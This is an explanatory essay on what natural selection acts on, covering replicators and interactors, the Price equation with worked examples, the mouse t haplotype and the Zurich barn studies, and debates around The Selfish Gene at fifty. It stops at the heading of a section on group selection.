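# What evolution acts on: genes, groups, memes, ideas and technologies as units of evolution

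## What counts as a unit of evolution

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin described this process in organisms in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. If dark moths on sooty trees escape more birds than pale ones do, and dark moths tend to have dark young, then the moths get darker over the generations without anyone intending it. This reasoning isn't specific to moths or even to living things, and biologists and philosophers have argued for more than half a century about which things it applies to.

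The best-known answer within biology is the gene-centred view, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). It holds that natural selection is best understood as competition among gene variants for representation in later generations. Critics reply that selection also acts on organisms and groups, and that people inherit a good deal through culture. Outside biology, Dawkins proposed the meme, a unit of culture that spreads as people copy it from one another, and other writers have given evolutionary accounts of scientific theories and machines. Whether theories or machines evolve in the same sense as moths depends a lot on the criteria for a unit of evolution, and there is limited agreement on those criteria.

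### Genes, variants and recombination

A gene, in the ordinary molecular sense, is a stretch of DNA, the long molecule whose sequence of chemical letters a cell copies before it divides. Many genes exist in several versions, called alleles or gene variants. The variants of one gene occupy the same place on a chromosome (one very long DNA molecule with its packaging), so each chromosome can carry only one. Most animals have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, matching chromosomes line up, swap segments and separate. This shuffling, called recombination, leaves each sperm or egg with a single set that mixes pieces of both sets.

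The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that recombination is less likely to cut through a shorter stretch of DNA. A short stretch can therefore pass intact through a great many generations, while the full combination of genes in a particular animal arises once and is broken up the next time that animal breeds. Williams accordingly defined the gene as "that which separates and recombines with appreciable frequency". He defined a gene that matters to evolution as any hereditary information on which selection is several or many times stronger than the rate at which the information changes by itself. That definition doesn't require DNA, so anything else that met it would also count.

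### Conditions, replicators and interactors

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the least demanding account of natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring correlate in what they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population changes. The correlation between parents and offspring can have any cause, including genes in the cell nucleus, inheritance through the rest of the cell, or culture. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total.

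These few conditions apply to things of very different sizes. Even molecules in a test tube can evolve. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it and an RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Lewontin's larger example is the population of virus inside each infected rabbit. The myxoma virus, which Australians introduced to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but virus collected from the wild in later years was milder even in laboratory rabbits. Mosquitoes carry the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so a strain that kills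 quickly dies with its host, while milder populations survive to found new ones. Mildness spreads this way although it has no advantage inside any single rabbit.

Lewontin expected selection among populations to be weaker than selection among their members in nearly every case. Selection at any level can go no faster than the units at that level are born and die, and a population usually outlives many generations of its members.

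His wording needs some repair. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness itself need not be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, height runs in families, and in the next generation height makes no difference to success. Average height has still gone up. Counting offspring can also mislead. Imagine two types of cell that each split into two, one type every day and the other every second day. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so the count shows no fitness differences, but the fast type grows by a factor of 2 a day against about 1.41 for the slow one and soon makes up almost the whole population. Godfrey-Smith summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members that causes different rates of reproduction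 and that offspring inherit.

Dawkins set a much stricter requirement for heredity. He argued that a unit of selection has to last through many generations of selection, and that organisms and groups do not last long enough. Replicators do, and he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A good replicator has longevity, fecundity (it gives rise to many copies) and copy-fidelity. Longevity refers to the chain of copies, since no individual molecule survives for long. Dawkins held that only genetic material qualifies as a replicator in biology, largely because of recombination. He used the word vehicle for the bodies that replicators build and through which they affect their own chances of being copied. A vehicle is a relatively discrete thing that houses replicators and that can be regarded as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate" them.

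The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that natural selection cannot act on single genes, because a predator or a winter kills or spares a whole animal. His objection may be compatible with Dawkins's view. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, reads the two as stressing different parts of an account of selection that both accept. Dawkins was strict about what passes between generations, while Gould was strict about what interacts with the environment and lives or dies.

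The philosopher of biology David Hull had given each role its own name in 1980. On his later definitions, a replicator is an entity that "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications", and an interactor is one that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In the moths, gene variants are the replicators and moths are the interactors. A question about "the" unit of selection is incomplete unless it specifies which role is meant. Hull also added a third category, the lineage, which is a chain of ancestors and descendants. Strictly speaking, lineages are what evolve. The line of moths gets darker over the generations, although no individual moth or gene does.

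Hull's interactor is similar to Dawkins's vehicle, but Hull gave replicators and interactors equal standing, while Dawkins treated replicators as primary. Dawkins later remarked that he had "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it". They also disagreed about which things are replicators. Hull accepted a whole organism as a replicator if it reproduces asexually, since it passes on its structure nearly unchanged. Dawkins counted only its genome, arguing that an organism cannot pass on changes to its body.

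Two roles are too few to sort the literature. In *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Lloyd distinguishes four questions that go by the same name: what the interactor is, what the replicator is, what benefits from the process, and what manifests the resulting adaptations. For the moths, one might say that the moth is the interactor and manifests the adaptations, while the gene variant is the replicator and benefits in the long run. These answers are compatible, so a biologist who holds that the organism is the unit of selection and another who holds that it is the gene may be answering different questions. Lloyd thinks the most common mistake is to treat an answer to one question as an answer to another, especially to assume that if selection acts on groups, groups must have adaptations of their own.

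Writers also disagree about what "adaptation" means. Some use it for any trait that selection has produced, and others only for a trait that works well for its owner. Williams took the stricter view. The embryologist C. H. Waddington had used artificial selection to make a developmental abnormality called bithorax common in his experiments, but Williams declined to call it an adaptation because he saw it as a disruption of development.

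The four questions don't seem equally good. Godfrey-Smith argues that there are facts about what gets copied, what interacts with its surroundings, and which entities had their survival or spread furthered by a trait, but that talk of who "ultimately" benefits is metaphor and describes no further fact. This seems right, and it resolves much of the dispute, but clarifying the vocabulary doesn't settle whether genes are the real causes of selection. A gene's effect on survival usually depends on the other genes around it, and people still disagree about whether one can average over those contexts and treat the average as a real causal power of the gene. If so, nearly every case of selection can be explained at the level of genes. Otherwise, gene-level accounts can still describe evolution accurately but get its causes wrong.

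### Selection without replicators

Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection does not require a replicator, although Dawkins and Hull both wrote as though it did. In a species with two sexes, no child is a copy of either parent. Yet average height rises if tall parents tend to have taller children than short parents do, and also have more of them. This requires only that parent and child resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from the population. That standard is comparative, whereas "largely intact" sounds absolute, and any fixed degree of resemblance short of perfection will be enough in some populations and too little in others.

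Godfrey-Smith accepts that height is heritable on Earth only because of underlying replicators, namely genes, but he denies that heredity had to work this way. He imagines an organism that starts life with DNA from its parents, uses it to make proteins, and then breaks the DNA down. At the end of its life, the proteins serve as the template for new DNA, which goes to the offspring. Variation passes between generations, carried first by DNA, then by protein, then by DNA again. If it passed through more physical forms, and more outside factors interfered at each conversion, at some point no single thing would account for the likeness between generations, though a tangle of causes would still transmit differences.

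No known organism turns protein back into DNA, but a young bird that learns its song from older birds makes a similar two-way conversion, turning sound into a pattern of nerve connections and later back into sound. Human culture is full of such conversions, most of them messier. Godfrey-Smith accepts that some cultural replicators exist, but suspects that they are rare or confined to theoretically unimportant cases such as photocopying.

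Godfrey-Smith keeps the concept of replication but repairs it, and his version is the most usable one available. Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X played a part in producing Y that is responsible for the similarity. By this definition a photocopy is a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does the copying. Genes likewise do nothing without the cell's machinery, and Godfrey-Smith remarks that "replicatee" would often be a better word than "replicator". A child's thumb is not a replicate of a parent's, because although thumbs appear reliably in every generation, a parent who has lost one still has children with the usual two.

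The argument is convincing about what selection strictly requires, but it leaves open whether selection without replicators could ever produce much. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry have given reasons to think that, because of the constraints of chemistry, living systems can reliably transmit an open-ended range of variants only by copying nucleic acids such as DNA from a template. The only other system they consider as powerful is human language. The role of replicators at the beginning of life is disputed. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave hold that selection favoured some variants among interacting molecules before replicators existed, which would make replicators a product of selection rather than a precondition for it. Godfrey-Smith, however, thought that replicators probably mattered most in the early stages of evolution.

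If heredity comes in degrees, natural selection probably has no sharp border, and Godfrey-Smith stops looking for one in his later work. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes how he starts from the Darwinian population, a collection of things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection, and arranges cases along a spectrum from paradigm to marginal. Burian's review, also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, notes that a set of parameters measures how Darwinian a population is. These parameters include how faithful inheritance is and how far differences in reproduction depend on differences in the individuals' own make-up.

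Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper contains a good marginal case. A disease kills one type in a population faster than another during a period when nobody reproduces. The make-up of the population changes for a systematic reason, but nothing passes to a new generation. Godfrey-Smith regards this as a fragment of natural selection, and thinks that how small a fragment can be and still deserve the name is an empty question. The same approach makes sense for memes and machines. We may be able to say in which respects and how strongly they evolve, even when there is no clear answer to whether they do.

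### The Price equation

One piece of mathematics covers all these cases at once. George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published it around 1970. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, it reads:

w̄Δz̄ = cov(w,z) + E(wΔz)

The symbols describe a set of ancestors and a set of descendants, where we know which descendants came from which ancestors. Each ancestor has a trait value, z, which can measure anything, and a fitness, w, which is the number of descendants it leaves. A bar means an average over all the ancestors, so w̄ is average fitness and z̄ is the average trait value. Δz is the average trait value of a single ancestor's descendants minus that ancestor's own value, while Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait value from ancestors to descendants. E also means an average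 over the ancestors, here of w times Δz. The covariance of fitness and trait, cov(w,z), is the average of w times z minus the product of their two averages. It is positive when ancestors with higher trait values tend to leave more descendants, and negative when they tend to leave fewer.

The derivation takes a few lines and requires no assumptions about genes or any other biology. The average trait among the descendants, multiplied by w̄, equals the average over ancestors of w(z + Δz), because each ancestor counts as many times as it has descendants. That average splits into E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides leaves w̄Δz̄ on the left and, because E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z, Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz) on the right.

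For example, two of four ancestors have trait value 1 and leave three copies each, while the other two have value 0 and leave one copy each.

| Ancestor | Trait (z) | Copies left (w) | Trait of copies, faithful | Trait of copies, with slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ancestors' average trait (z) is 0.50 and their average fitness (w) is 2. The average of w times z is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With faithful copying, every Δz is zero, so the second term is zero. Then 2Δz̄ = 0.5, and the average rises by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same result, since six of the eight descendants have value 1.

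If every copy of a 1 instead comes out as 2/3, the fitnesses and ancestral traits are unchanged, so the covariance is still 0.5. But A and B each have Δz = −1/3, and the second term is (3 × −1/3 + 3 × −1/3)/4 = −0.5. The two terms cancel, and the six descendants at 2/3 and two at 0 average 0.50, the same as the original population. Selection is as strong as before, but faulty copying undoes all of its effect, so somebody who looked only at the averages would conclude that nothing had happened. An earlier paper in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), treats this kind of balance between selection and transmission as a general way in which a population can stay the same.

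Whether selection is "as strong as before" depends on how the total change is divided. The transmission term weights each change by fitness, so slippage counts for more in the copies of a successful ancestor. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version that removes this weighting and measures selection by the covariance of fitness with the descendants' trait instead of the ancestors'. In the slipping case, that gives 1/3 for selection and −1/3 for transmission. The total is still zero, but by Okasha's measure selection has weakened. Godfrey-Smith sees no deep reason to prefer one division to the other, because the effects of fitness and inheritance overlap and any division has to assign the overlap to some term. He objects to Okasha's measure because it can be positive when the ancestors do not differ in the trait at all, which hardly looks like selection on the trait.

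Some people think the equation is worthless because it follows from definitions alone. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that you win by scoring one more goal than the opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is just what a child needs to hear if she doesn't yet know what the game is about. The equation defines selection and does not predict its results. Frank likewise concedes that it is a tautology, but defends it as a useful way to rewrite a change that one already knows. Both sides can be right. Predicting what a population will look like in ten generations takes a model with specific assumptions, and the equation supplies none, but that same lack of assumptions makes it attractive for comparing genes with songs.

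The Price equation doesn't determine what the units of selection are. Gardner takes the unit to be whatever entity the equation's index runs over, and the analyst chooses that entity. The equation also can't show that lineages exist because, as Frank notes, it would still hold even if one assigned descendants to ancestors arbitrarily.

A positive covariance between a trait and reproduction doesn't show that the trait is responsible for the success. Godfrey-Smith points out that it can also arise when individuals with high trait values have more offspring by accident, or when a useless trait accompanies a useful one. One remedy, which Okasha and Gardner both use, is to replace an individual's actual number of offspring with the expected number, so that luck averages out. Godfrey-Smith answers that an outcome can match the expectation and still be accidental. One needs the causal fact that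 differences in the trait were partly responsible for the differences in reproduction, and he thinks plain words express that better than any existing formula.

The equation is most useful in the study of culture, where copying often alters what it copies. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking five singers from the previous generation as models. The trait was the unpredictability of the song. Simple songs repeat their phrases and are easy to learn. In the first run, singers of simple songs attracted more learners, who reproduced the average of what they heard without bias. In the second, learners picked their models at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, elaborate singers had prestige and attracted more learners, but those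 learners simplified the songs by more than enough to make up for it. Songs got simpler in all three runs, along almost identical curves. Selection explains the trend in the first run, is absent from the second, and opposes the trend throughout the third.

Biologists can usually take a steady trend in an inherited trait as evidence of selection, because the transmission term, which measures change introduced in copying, is normally close to zero. Cells copy DNA in the same way whatever the sequence does, and mutations arise whether or not they are useful. But people may change a song to suit their tastes as they learn it, so a steady trend in songs could come from transmission instead of selection.

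### Five questions for any case

Disputes about whether something evolves are easier to handle when we break them into these five questions. The questions apply to both a mouse chromosome and a patent.

1. **What is copied, and how faithfully?** An answer has to name a level of detail. Someone who retells a joke may keep the punchline exactly and hardly a word of the rest.

2. **Are there lineages?** A gene variant descends from one earlier copy. Each of Nettle's singers descends from five, and Price's arithmetic can cope with that by giving every ancestor a fractional share. But the more sources a thing draws on, the less there is that one could call its line of descent.

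3. **What competes?** Two variants of a gene exclude each other from the same place on a chromosome. Two songs can live in one head quite comfortably, so for songs one has to say what the contest is over, whether that is attention, memory or time on stage.

4. **Does success depend on the variant's own properties?** A song may spread because it is catchy, or because a famous person happened to sing it. Only the first is selection on catchiness.

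5. **Does change come from selection or from alterations made in transmission?** A trend will not settle this, as Nettle's three curves make plain. One needs to know who copied from whom and what the copies looked like next to their models, and outside genetics such records are scarce.

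## A mouse chromosome that spreads at its carriers' expense

Some house mice carry an altered version of chromosome 17 called the t haplotype. A haplotype is a run of gene variants on one chromosome that offspring inherit together. A male with one t copy and one ordinary copy passes t to up to 90% of his young, instead of the usual half or so. With most kinds of t, embryos that inherit it from both parents die in the womb. The t haplotype has nevertheless existed in mice for an estimated 1.5 to 2 million years.

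Selfish genetic elements, such as t, are stretches of DNA that spread even though they harm the organisms carrying them. They support the gene-centred view more strongly than any other kind of case, because anyone who considered only what is good for a mouse would expect t to disappear.

*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes how t gets its advantage. A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without t. The haplotype produces a poison that stops sperm from swimming properly and an antidote that protects only the sperm that carry t, so they make up most of the sperm that can still fertilize an egg. Biologists call this biased transmission "drive". Carrier females pass t to the usual half of their young.

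In the molecular sense, t is many genes, since it takes up about a third of the chromosome, some 35 million chemical letters. But four segments of it are reversed relative to the ordinary chromosome, and these inversions almost completely prevent recombination. The whole block therefore passes intact from parent to offspring and competes with the ordinary version for the same place. This means t behaves as a single gene under Williams's definition, which is whatever separates and recombines with appreciable frequency.

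### The expected balance

Drive raises the frequency of t and the embryo deaths lower it, so we can work out where the two should balance. Suppose that mice mate at random and that carriers are otherwise as healthy and fertile as other mice. Let H be the share of adults that carry t, and m the share of a carrier male's offspring that inherit t from him. No adult has two copies, because embryos with two copies die.

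Carrier females put t into half their eggs, so t is in H/2 of all eggs. It is in mH of all the sperm that fertilize them. A share mH²/2 of embryos therefore get two copies and die. The share with exactly one copy is (H/2)(1 − mH) + (1 − H/2)mH, which simplifies to H/2 + mH − mH². To get the share of carriers in the next generation, we divide this by the share of embryos that survive, 1 − mH²/2. At the balance point the answer is H again. Cancelling H and rearranging gives:

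H² − 2H + (2m − 1)/m = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is H = 1 − √((1 − m)/m). If transmission is fair (m = 0.5), H is zero and t dies out. If m were 1, every adult would be a carrier and half of all embryos would die. For m = 0.9, the square root is 1/3, so two thirds of adults should be carriers.

At this balance, one egg in three carries t, and so do 60% of the successful sperm. Of 150 embryos, 30 therefore have two copies and die, 80 have one copy and 40 have none. Carriers make up 80 of the 120 survivors, which is still two thirds. t stays equally common even though carriers of either sex lose 30% of their young this way and non-carriers lose none. The size of this loss depends on how common t is. While t is rare, carriers hardly ever mate with each other, so few embryos die and the share of carriers grows by about 40% a generation.

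Whether t spreads by selection or by a bias in transmission depends on which units we count as ancestors in the Price equation. If the ancestors are mice, those carrying t tend to leave fewer surviving young, so the covariance is negative. Drive appears in the transmission term, which is positive and cancels the covariance. If the ancestors are single copies of the chromosome, copying is faithful, so the transmission term is zero. Drive and embryo deaths then both count as selection, because both affect how many copies a chromosome leaves.

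### What happened in a Swiss barn

Wild mice carry t much less often than this. In surveys of several subspecies, t made up 5% to 15% of the copies of its stretch of chromosome, so 10% to 30% of mice were carriers. Biologists have puzzled over the gap for more than half a century and call it the t frequency paradox.

The best evidence on this chromosome comes from a 72-square-metre farm building near Zurich, where researchers settled 12 wild mice in 2002, four of them carriers. The researchers provide food, water and 40 nest boxes, and the mice can come and go through gaps in the walls and roof. They check the boxes every week and take a tissue sample from each pup at about 13 days old, so they know the genotype of nearly every mouse born there and can usually identify its parents.

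About 48% of the first 50 adults carried t. Manser and colleagues followed 2,177 pups up to summer 2008, when the fitted trend in the share of carriers had fallen to about 9%. Carrier females outlived other females, and carrier males survived about as well as other males, so poor health didn't explain the fall. Neither did inbreeding, which hadn't changed.

The researchers suspected polyandry, in which a female mates with more than one male for the same litter. A male carrier disables many of his own sperm, so he is at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's. If all his t sperm work and make up 90% of his working sperm, he has about 56% as many working sperm as an ordinary male and should father about 36% of a shared litter. In laboratory trials carriers fathered only 11%, so t must do other damage besides reducing the number of working sperm. In 2011 the group had only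 four mixed litters of its own from which to estimate this disadvantage, and had to assume how often females mated with several males. Its simulations fitted the decline much better when 60% or 95% of females did so than when none did.

*Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) reports that 47% of 682 litters born between 2006 and 2010 had more than one father. Because some females mate with two males but have a litter by only one of them, the researchers estimated the true rate of polyandry to be higher, at 61%. Among 249 males that had fathered young, carriers of t did as well as other males when they had no competition, but competition reduced their success more. Only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns carried t, whereas the model without polyandry predicts 66%.

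We can roughly check whether a polyandry rate of 61% is enough to stop t from spreading. While t is rare, a carrier who shares a litter nearly always shares it with a non-carrier, and fathers 11.3% of it instead of half, which is 77% less than an equal share. If a fraction p of females mate with two males, carriers on average father 1 − 0.774p times as many young as other males. They pass t to 90% of those young instead of 50%, so drive and sperm competition cancel when 0.9 × (1 − 0.774p) = 0.5, which gives p = 0.57. In the full model that Manser and colleagues used, the threshold is 58%, with a margin of error from 52% to 74%. The estimated polyandry rate is only slightly above the 58% threshold.

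This explains why t failed to spread in the barn, but probably not why it declined so fast. By the same calculation, with 61% polyandry, a rare t would decline by only about 2% a generation. Starting from 48% carriers, the population would still have about 30% after seven generations, or roughly by summer 2008, but the actual figure was about 9%. The researchers acknowledge that polyandry may be more common than can be detected from the litters, and chance has large effects in such a small population.

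Females might also avoid carrier males. Lindholm and colleagues, in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (2013), found that carrier males in this population sired 30% more offspring with non-carrier females than with carrier females, and that a difference of 17.6% remained after allowing for dead embryos. But later laboratory tests with observed matings found no sign that females discriminate. There is also no evidence that females evolved to mate with more males because of t. The tendency to mate with multiple males was barely heritable in the barn, if at all, although matings between two carriers were so rare there that the study could easily have missed an effect.

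Carriers may also have left the barn. An earlier field study there had found that young carriers were 48% more likely to emigrate than other young mice at average population density, and that the difference grew as the barn got more crowded. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* (Runge and Lindholm, 2021) tested this on 136 laboratory-bred mice, half of them carriers. The mice lived in outdoor enclosures in groups of 8 or 16, and could leave only by swimming across a water barrier. Twenty-four left, 16 of them carriers. The effect of carrying t only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the experiment didn't confirm that crowding increases it.

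t would benefit from its carriers moving out, because it does best where it is rare and females mostly mate once. Other mice may also push carriers out, but researchers have found no evidence that mice in this population can tell which mice carry t. The haplotype eventually died out in the barn.

### The argument from persistence

Williams and Dawkins based their general argument on ordinary genes rather than oddities like t, and it starts from how long things last. Williams used Socrates as his example, in a passage that *GC Williams and Socrates* (2013) reprints. Socrates was the product of his parents' genes, his experiences and the food he ate. Williams argued that selection among phenotypes, meaning bodies and their behaviour, cannot by itself produce cumulative change, because phenotypes are "extremely temporary manifestations".

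Socrates's genotype, his full combination of genes, was lost when he died. In *Foxes in the Show*, Dawkins recalls a paragraph that gripped his Oxford students and quotes its central claim that "meiosis and recombination destroy genotypes as surely as death". (Meiosis is the cell division that produces sperm and eggs.) A descendant of Socrates ten generations later would have had about a thousandth of his DNA on average, but a gene within that thousandth would usually have been identical to his.

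If genes are what lasts, adaptations that take thousands of generations to build have to accumulate as changes in which genes are common. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Williams wrote that selection favours a gene only for its "average effectiveness" in producing individuals that increase its representation in later generations. The average matters because recombination keeps combining a gene with different genes. A variant that is very useful in one rare combination and mildly harmful in all the others will decline.

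This is a good argument that genes are replicators, but it doesn't show that selection acts on them. A stretch of DNA that does nothing persists just as well as a useful one. Persistence explains how the results of selection can add up. The argument also doesn't pick out any particular size of gene. A bacterium that divides in two passes on its whole genome, and in mice the inversions hold a third of a chromosome together, so the unit that lasts is as large as recombination allows.

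### Whether selection "sees" genes

Gould also made his objection about predators and winters in The New York Review of Books, asking why anyone would move the action to the genes when organisms are "plainly doing the struggling and reproducing". His objection is persuasive for most genes.

Drive is hard to describe if the organism is the only thing that selection can act on. When t sperm disable the others inside one healthy male, a sperm's success depends on which chromosome it carries. The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a similar element called Dox on its X chromosome, and a gene on another chromosome, Nmy, suppresses it, so two parts of one animal's genome work against each other.

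Gould's later position allows for such cases. In *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, Gould and Lloyd (1999) argue that the causal units of selection are interactors, not replicators, and that genes can be interactors. By that standard t is both a replicator and an interactor, while most genes are only replicators and the organism is the interactor. It seems right to concede to Dawkins that selection sometimes acts directly on genes, without making that the general rule.

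The Zurich mice also show that a gene's advantage at one level can be outweighed by a disadvantage at another. A carrier male passes on t more often than the ordinary chromosome, but carriers lose to non-carriers when males compete. In the barn, t lost more through that competition than it gained from drive. A gene-centred biologist can correctly say that t was less effective on average than the ordinary chromosome, but calculating that average requires knowing how the males fared against each other.

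### Causes and bookkeeping

The philosopher Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin made this kind of worry a general objection in 1982. They argued that gene frequencies can reflect the results of selection without explaining them. Their main example was heterozygote advantage, in which individuals with two different variants of a gene do better than those with two copies of the same variant. The textbook case is the sickle-cell variant of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One copy of the variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia.

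Suppose, with invented numbers, that malaria kills a quarter of the people who have two ordinary copies, that everyone with one copy of each survives, and that everyone with two sickle copies dies. In a group of 100 births where the sickle variant makes up 20% of all copies, we get:

| | Two ordinary copies | One of each | Two sickle copies | Sickle share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born | 64 | 32 | 4 | 20% |
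| Survive | 48 | 32 | 0 | 20% |

A fifth of the children die, and whether a child dies depends heavily on its genotype, but the gene frequencies don't change. Of the 40 sickle copies, 32 survive, and of the 160 ordinary copies, 128 do, so both variants have an average fitness of 0.8. Someone who knew only those two averages would conclude that there was no selection.

Sober and Lewontin thought the averages were artefacts, because they are calculated from the survival of people with particular pairs of variants, and it is the pairs that cause the differences in survival. They also held that a real cause should push in the same direction wherever it acts. The sickle variant helps people who also have an ordinary copy but kills those who have two sickle copies, so it has no consistent effect of its own for selection to act on.

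The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) that the other copy is part of a gene's environment. The sickle variant does well alongside an ordinary copy and badly alongside a second sickle copy, just as a dark moth does well on sooty bark and badly on pale bark. Biologists routinely average a moth's prospects over the sooty and pale trees in a wood, and nobody denies that selection acts on moths. If averaging over contexts is illegitimate for genes, it should be illegitimate for moths too. Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that one can describe any case of selection adequately at the level of genes, and that there is no further fact about what selection "really" acts on.

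In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) rejects that conclusion. She argues that seeing selection from the gene's point of view leaves the other questions about units open, that there are interactors to find, and that gene-level accounts of causes are not independent of accounts at other levels.

Sterelny and Kitcher are right about averaging, and Sober and Lewontin's demand that a cause always act in the same direction is too strict, since hardly anything in biology would meet it. But the comparison with moths misses the fact that a sickle copy and its partner live or die together, because they are in the same child, while a moth and the tree it sits on do not. Treating the partner as environment gives the right numbers but omits the fact that malaria acts on the child as a whole. The bookkeeping objection therefore shows that gene-level accounts leave something out, but not that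 they can't explain anything.

The t haplotype has effects of both kinds. Its drive passes even Sober and Lewontin's strict test, at least where no suppressor is present, because t disables ordinary sperm in carrier males generally. Its lethal effect depends on the partner copy, as in sickle-cell disease. The formula that gives two thirds therefore balances selection between chromosomes within a male against selection between whole embryos.

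### The Selfish Gene at fifty

Critics and defenders returned to *The Selfish Gene* in 2026, its fiftieth anniversary. Much of their debate was about how genes work in development, which is a different subject from selection.

*How the Central Dogma and the Theory of Selfish Genes Misled...* (Noble and Noble, 2025) is mostly about development. The Central Dogma is Francis Crick's principle that sequence information passes from DNA to RNA to protein and never from protein back to DNA. Denis Noble, a physiologist, and Raymond Noble say that Dawkins and others wrongly took this principle to mean that the genome determines the organism. They quote Dawkins saying that if someone carved Denis Noble's DNA sequence in granite, people could use it 10,000 years later to recreate his identical twin. They also point out that genomics has not produced cures for schizophrenia, cancers or heart disease.

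Even if the Nobles are right about all of this, it has little bearing on whether selection is competition among gene variants. Selection requires one variant to leave more copies than another on average, given everything else that goes into making an animal. That can happen even if no gene builds a trait on its own and the genome isn't a blueprint. The Nobles warn that comparing variants reveals only the effects of the difference between them, not everything the gene does. That is a fair warning for medicine, but selection between the variants depends only on that difference. Their observation that cells buffer organisms against most genetic changes is more relevant, because selection usually can't act on a change that has no effect on the organism.

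They also object that DNA does not copy itself. Outside a cell, they say, copying makes about one error in every few thousand letters, while a living cell's proofreading reduces that to one in 10 billion. This objection matters if a replicator has to do its own copying, but Godfrey-Smith's definition requires only that the original be responsible for the copy's likeness to it.

The Nobles' complaint about definitions does concern selection. Dawkins adopted Williams's definition of a gene as a portion of chromosome that lasts long enough to serve as a unit of selection. But in a 2009 debate, the biologist Lynn Margulis cited single-celled organisms that inherit changes to their outer membrane, and Dawkins offered to count such a change as an "honorary" gene. The Nobles say that if anything inherited can be a gene, the theory is a tautology that no evidence could refute.

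They are partly right, since "selection favours whatever gets inherited more" would be empty on its own. But particular gene-level models are easy to test. The model of t predicted that two thirds of mice would be carriers. That prediction failed, and trying to explain the failure led biologists to sperm competition. Nobody took the failure as evidence against the gene-centred view itself, which suggests that the view is more a way of building models than a hypothesis that one experiment could overturn.

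The Nobles also call the word "selfish" invalid, both literally and as a metaphor. Decades earlier, Dawkins had answered a similar complaint from the philosopher Mary Midgley. He said he was using "selfish" in a special technical sense, and that critics must judge the theory by that definition even if they dislike it. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't stop readers from taking the word in its ordinary sense.

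That confusion came up again in October 2026, when the historian Nathaniel Comfort criticized the book in *Nature*. Comfort objected to its determinism, to its picture of the organism as a passive vehicle, and to what he saw as its implication that traits such as aggression are hard-wired. The evolutionary biologist Coyne (2026) replied in *Nathaniel Comfort's misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50* that selfish genes need not produce selfish individuals, since a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives who carry the same gene. His best evidence about selection is transposable elements, stretches of DNA that insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome and so multiply without helping the organism. He also says there are almost no known cases of evolutionary change based on chemical marks on DNA, other than marks that the DNA itself specifies.

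Coyne concedes more than he needs to when he agrees that organisms are passive because selfish genes produced everything organisms do. One can think that selection is competition among gene variants and still reject both hard-wiring and passivity, which are claims about development and behaviour.

Tanghe's criticism in *The Selfish Gene at 50* (2025) is entirely about selection. He calls *The Selfish Gene* both a milestone and a millstone, because its original theory has stayed influential when most theories develop beyond the work that made them famous. He also thinks Dawkins advanced its message for the wrong reason, as a misguided argument against group selection. Prosocial World (2022) had published much the same objection. A gene can put its carriers at a disadvantage within their own group and still spread, if groups with many carriers do well enough compared with other groups. The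 gene is still the replicator in that case, so we can't determine whether groups are ever interactors by showing that genes are the replicators.

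## Hens selected by the cage: whether selection acts on groups

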